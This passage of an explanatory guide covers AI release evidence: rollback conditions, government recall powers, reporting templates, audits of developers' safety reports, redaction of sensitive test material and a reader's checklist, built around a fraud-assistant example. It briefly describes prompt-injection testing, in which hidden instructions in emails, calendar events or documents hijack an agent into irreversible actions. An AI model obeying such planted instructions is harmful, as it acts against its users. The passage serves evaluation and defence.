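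For agents, the list of things to roll back includes actions. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, warn that malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page can lead an agent to take irreversible actions. The safeguards they describe include "rollback hooks", points in the software where a system can check an action or undo it. These don't help once a victim has read an email, but the fraud company could hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, to leave time to cancel. Guidance from six security agencies in five countries, quoted by TinyFish, advises "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" when organisations deploy agents.

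A company needs less evidence before releasing an assistant if it can withdraw it quickly. In the earlier example, a wrong release was 100 times as bad as a needless delay, so starting from even odds, the evidence factor had to be 0.01 or less. Suppose that ratio assumed the assistant would fail at twice its limit for a year, giving about 1,040 harmful answers. If the company would notice the problem and withdraw the assistant within three weeks, there would be about 60. If the harm is proportional to the number of harmful answers, the ratio falls from 100 to about 6, and a factor of 0.17 is enough. The company can claim this reduction only if it has tested its monitoring and practised the withdrawal.

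No such reduction applies to published weights, or to a harm so severe that a single case would be unacceptable. In both situations, the developer needs its full evidence before release, and for published weights that evidence can't depend on safeguards that users can remove. Testers should attack the model without those safeguards, retrain it as a determined attacker would, and leave a margin for better tools that appear later. For developers who are unsure, the EU code suggests offering access through their own servers first and holding back the weights.

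### Who else may stop a release

Under the EU code, a developer that can no longer justify a model's risks must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The European Commission can now take enforcement action too, including recalls. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for this power.

The main argument for letting an outside body order a rollback is that it could protect people who bear the risk but have no say in accepting it. It could also apply one rule to every developer, so that a careful developer wouldn't lose customers by being the only one to withdraw a model. A government may also learn of a threat that the developer hasn't seen or can't assess without secret intelligence.

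The June order illustrates the case against letting a government stop a release. It took a product away from hundreds of millions of people, some of whom used it to defend computer systems, over what Anthropic considered a minor finding. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can prevent every narrow attack. A government that can stop a release without giving reasons could also use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or punishment.

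Anthropic was defending its own product, and a government facing a possible national security threat may have to act before it can prove the threat is real. The company does want governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is open, fair and based on technical facts.

The parts of a rollback condition are a reasonable test for such a law. Developers should know in advance what kind of finding could lead to an order, who can issue it, how long it lasts without further evidence, and what they must show to restore service. An emergency order could come first, with detailed reasons a few days later and an independent body to review both. In June, Anthropic had to work with the government to set the conditions for restoring Fable 5 while the model was offline.

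## Publishing a report and checking someone else's

The fraud company now has a verdict, signed acceptances of risk and a set of rollback conditions. Nobody outside the company has seen them, including the banks whose customers could lose money. The company has to decide what to publish, and outsiders will then need to judge whether the published material is credible.

### What the templates leave out

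No published template covers the whole record. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Kaur's 22-row template, from July 2026, covers attack tests that found no failures, and testers complete one copy for each kind of harm. The table compares STREAM's summary checklist and Kaur's template with the fields of a complete report.

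| Field | STREAM checklist | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold | Yes, as results that would rule a capability in or out | Partly, as the strength of evidence required |
| Target | Yes, with the safeguards active during the test | No |
| Target digest | No | No |
| Harness | Partly, under elicitation | No |
| Task distribution | Partly, with one sample question | Yes, compared with real use |
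| Coverage gaps | No | Partly |
| Attacker budget | No | Partly, as the type of attack and number of trials |
| Elicitation | Yes | Yes |
| Positive control | No | Yes |
| Evaluation awareness | No | No |
| Trials | Yes | Yes, with the correlation between them |
| Result and upper bound | Partly, as any measure of uncertainty | Yes |
| Judge | Partly, as a comparison with other graders | No |
| Verdict | Yes, as overall conclusions | Partly, as the strongest claim the test supports |
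| Residual risk and who accepted it | No | No |
| Rollback conditions | Partly, as findings that would overturn the conclusions | No |
| Publication and review | Partly, as disagreements and time allowed for review | No |

A company could complete both templates without stating who accepted the remaining risk or what would make it withdraw the product. One row of Kaur's template lets testers either estimate the correlation between prompts from the run or give an upper limit for it, but if the run has no failures, they can only give an upper limit.

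Two of Kaur's rows would improve the fraud company's own record. One shows whether the system responds consistently when testers reword or translate the same request. The other shows the success rate of attacks from families that the testers held back. If the company's engineers had tuned the filters on 50 of the 60 families, the other ten would show whether the filters recognise fraud in general or only those 50 families.

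The US government's guidance is narrower. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft NIST AI 800-2 of January 2026 has three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Accepting a risk and planning a rollback come after all three. The draft's scope also excludes campaigns by human attackers, so it is no guide to recording their hours and skills. In November, the centre responsible for it requested comments on a further draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's new name for AI, and uplift is the extra help that people get from a model compared with other tools.)

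The centre's own assessments are a useful model of layout. In its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI, as the centre was then called, left space for the developer's results beside its own and noted that the developer had published none on agent security. CAISI tested whether hidden instructions in emails, calendar events and documents could hijack the model. For each combination of task and channel, it chose the best of 31 public attacks on one set of examples and measured that attack on another, so that lucky successes during selection would not inflate the result.

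CAISI's charts show standard errors, which suit a test with many failures. The fraud company should not report standard errors, because the usual formula gives zero when a test has no failures, even if the test is short.

Guidance from the international network of government institutes doesn't fill the gap either. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results, which are the two hardest parts of the fraud company's report.

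### What audits of published reports found

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, then all three settled the differences. They also sent their scores to the companies for comment.

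Of 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and seven were met by none. No report printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation or specified a finding that would overturn its conclusions. Each company did some things better than the others. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals on a virology test but no scores from human experts, while the other two companies gave expert scores but no confidence intervals.

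A test's format can hide a difference between two models. OpenAI used a version of that virology test in which the model picks a single answer, and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had named the format it used, but a reader who didn't know that the format might be too easy would have concluded that the newer model was no more capable.

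These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so most others were probably worse. They are also more than a year old, so they can't show what developers do now. Kaur's July 2026 review has the same limitation, because the nine disclosures it covers date from 2023 to May 2025. Only one harm rate in those disclosures came with exact numbers of failures and trials.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger and more recent audit that covers AI benchmarks in general. It checked whether about 102,000 results for 5,816 models came with the basic settings needed to repeat each test, such as how randomly the model picks its words and how long its answers may be. At least one setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For tests of agents, every result lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the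 run.

On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none. Some of the missing settings may exist in papers that the database did not capture, since much of its data came from leaderboards and automatic converters. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5 per cent threshold, and nobody can work out why without the settings.

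Other releases come with no safety results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine of those had a result available by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately. The 3.6 per cent figure may also understate current practice, because the count goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results.

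Publishing results without naming the models causes a similar problem. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by CAICT, a Chinese government-affiliated institute. In July 2025, CAICT rated two of 15 models high risk and nine medium. ChinAI notes that most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous. Such results can show that a problem exists, but a company choosing a model can't use them to tell which ones to avoid.

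### What a company may withhold

Some details are dangerous to publish. A list of prompts that get past the filters would show fraudsters how to bypass them, and published test prompts may contaminate later tests. Other details would reveal a customer's private conversations or help a competitor.

The fraud company can sort its record into three tiers. The public tier contains the claim, the counts, the judge's error rates, the coverage gaps, the verdict and the rollback conditions, none of which would help a fraudster much. The second tier contains the attack prompts and filter settings, which trusted outsiders, such as a regulator or a bank's fraud team, can read in confidence. Customers' conversations stay in the private tier, except for extracts an investigator needs.

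McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer who withholds sensitive details share them with an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. Readers still can't check the details themselves, but they know someone without a stake in the release has done so.

The company should also publish a notice of what it removed. For the prompts, the notice could read: "We have withheld all 845 attack prompts because fraudsters could reuse them. The verdict depends on these prompts, and no outsider has read them yet." The notice can also include a hash of the prompt file, so that a regulator who asks for the prompts a year later can confirm that nobody has replaced them.

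METR's November 2026 assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic shows how a report can tell readers about evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

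The notice is valuable because it shows readers how little of the argument they can check, but it doesn't let them check any more of it. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. Much of the missing evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who trusts METR's honesty might still have interpreted it differently.

A reviewer who doesn't mention redactions may have approved them or may never have assessed them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a February 2026 report for which Anthropic had not asked METR to assess any specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR pointed this out and said it had not reviewed whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. Without that statement, readers might have assumed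 that METR had approved the omissions.

The middle tier is now in dispute in the UK Parliament. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, writing in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that reasons for not publishing material do not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

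Byrne's argument is stronger than the reason Anthropic has given, because competitors would gain nothing from a copy that stayed inside the committee. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, or doubt that a committee of politicians could interpret the evidence, but it raises neither concern in its letter. Developers and governments could avoid such disputes by agreeing on who belongs in the trusted tier before an assessment begins.

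### What the law requires in December 2026

Laws on frontier AI apply to the developers of the most advanced models. They would not apply to the fraud company unless it trained such a model itself, but it may depend on a supplier that has to comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A summary can satisfy the law without giving the number of trials or the judge's error rate.

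New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's law allows 15 days for incident reports.

Neither state requires an outside audit, but Illinois will from 2028 under SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

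The EU's code of practice requires the fullest explanation of why a developer accepted a risk. Each model report must justify the decision in detail and give the evaluation results. In California, a company's framework must explain how it reviews risks when deciding on a release, but the company need not publish its reasons for accepting the risk of a particular model. The EU code also normally requires independent evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without success. Most of the information required by the code goes to officials, so the public may learn less from its detailed reports than from California's short summaries.

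### The fraud assistant's completed record

This is the company's record for the release in English text. The pilot in voice and other languages has its own acceptance entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With safeguards on, the assistant gives usable help with fraud in no more than 1 in 200 attempts in English text by an outsider with a customer account and the budget below |
| Threshold | 0.5 per cent, from 500 tolerated harmful answers in 100,000 expected attempts a year; registered before the second run |
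| Target | Release version with its model, settings, instructions, tools and filters; voice and other languages off |
| Target digest | SHA-256 of the manifest; identical before and after the run |
| Harness | Logging software, with its version and hash; people wrote and sent the attacks |
| Task distribution | 845 attacks drawn from reported scams, no two using the same trick, some through the assistant's tools |
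| Coverage gaps | Scams that nobody had reported; voice and other languages, which the claim excludes |
| Attacker budget | People who have investigated fraud, using ordinary accounts and replying to refusals as often as the claim allows; hours and costs in the log |
| Elicitation | Attackers adapted to each answer within a conversation |
| Positive control | None in this run |
| Evaluation awareness | No sign that the assistant recognised the test |
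| Trials | 845 independent conversations, each run once |
| Result and upper bound | No flagged failures; upper bound just under 0.5 per cent if the judge catches 71 per cent of harmful answers |
| Judge | AI model that caught 80 of 100 known harmful answers; 95 per cent interval from 71 to 87 per cent |
| Verdict | Pass for English text; insufficient evidence for voice and other languages |
| Residual risk | Up to 500 harmful answers a year, accepted by the managers who set the threshold |
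| Rollback conditions | 19 harmful answers in a week bring in a stricter filter within four hours; a running total of 10 leads to withdrawal unless the count is wrong; other triggers include a changed digest |
| Publication and review | Attack prompts and filter settings withheld from the public; the company paid for the test; no outside review yet |
| Earlier runs | 600 related prompts, no flagged failures, insufficient evidence |

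Two entries in the table should concern a reader. The first is the lack of a positive control, which means nobody knows how often these attackers would have broken an assistant with a known fault. The upper bound is calculated directly from the share of attacks that succeeded, so it doesn't need that figure, but it assumes that real fraudsters are no better than the people the company hired. The second is that everyone who has checked the work so far had a connection to the company. Both gaps are easy to see because the table has a row for each, although the report would look stronger without those rows.

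### Checking someone else's pass

The checks below start with those that take only a few minutes' reading. A reader who finds a problem at any step can stop and treat the verdict as insufficient evidence until the developer resolves it.

1. Compare the claim with the product. If customers can use the product by voice and the testers used only text, the pass does not cover voice.
2. Check the version. The digest of the released product should match the tested one. If the report gives no digest, compare the model's full name, the dates and the safeguards.
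3. Find the threshold and the date when the company set it. If the date is later than the results, the company may have chosen a limit that the system had already met.
4. Find the number of trials, the number of failures and what the testers counted as one trial. The phrase "no harmful outputs observed" is useless without them.
5. Work out whether the test was long enough, using the sum below.
6. Look for related trials. Variants of one trick, repeated answers to one prompt and messages within one campaign all count for less than separate trials. The most cautious reading counts each group once.
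7. Compare the simulated attacker with a real one. Check whether the testers could reply to refusals, how much they spent, and whether any attacking model refused to write attacks.
8. Look for reasons why the test might have missed a fault, such as a positive control that also produced no failures, or signs that the model recognised the test.
9. Read the notice of what the company withheld. If the verdict depends on it, look for a statement from an independent party who has seen it.

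For a run without failures, the rule of three gives the sum in step 5. The smallest adequate number of independent trials is roughly

3 / (threshold × judge's sensitivity).

The reader should use the low end of the sensitivity interval to calculate the required sample size. With a threshold of 0.5 per cent and a sensitivity of 71 per cent, it is 3/(0.005 × 0.71), or about 845. If a report gives no sensitivity, the reader can still use about 600 as a minimum, because even a perfect judge would require that many.

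Suppose the product team had published its first result as "600 attacks, no failures: pass". A reader would have stopped at step 1, because the product then included voice. A reader interested only in English text would have stopped at step 3, because the company had no threshold. If that reader had supplied one, step 5 would have shown that 600 attacks were fewer than the 845 needed. Step 6 would have ruled out a pass, because the attacks came from only 60 families. Counting each family once gives 60 trials and an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the failure rate, which is ten times the limit even before allowing for the judge's errors.

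Real reports can fail in the same way. Kaur considers a developer that finds no harmful outputs on AdvBench's 520 prompts when testing for a harm that would be unacceptable at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The developer may claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174, and Kaur argues that it should publish that figure instead of announcing that it found none.

Some failed checks are easy to fix. A developer may have measured its judge carefully but forgotten to include the result, and an email could be enough to get it. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades the reporting, not the test, so a bad score doesn't show that the testing was poor, and a complete report can describe a weak test. A missing number doesn't show that the system is dangerous either, so the reader should change the verdict from a pass to insufficient evidence, not to a fail.

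The fraud company's second run narrowly satisfies step 5. If the judge's interval had started at 70 per cent instead of 71, the company would have needed about 855 trials, and 845 would not have been enough. The run doesn't yet satisfy step 9, because the verdict depends on attack prompts that no outsider has read. A bank that wants to rely on the pass should therefore treat it as insufficient evidence until an independent party has read the prompts. The bank's own fraud team could do this in confidence. The bank might also ask the company to label another hundred harmful answers, to estimate more precisely how many the judge misses.
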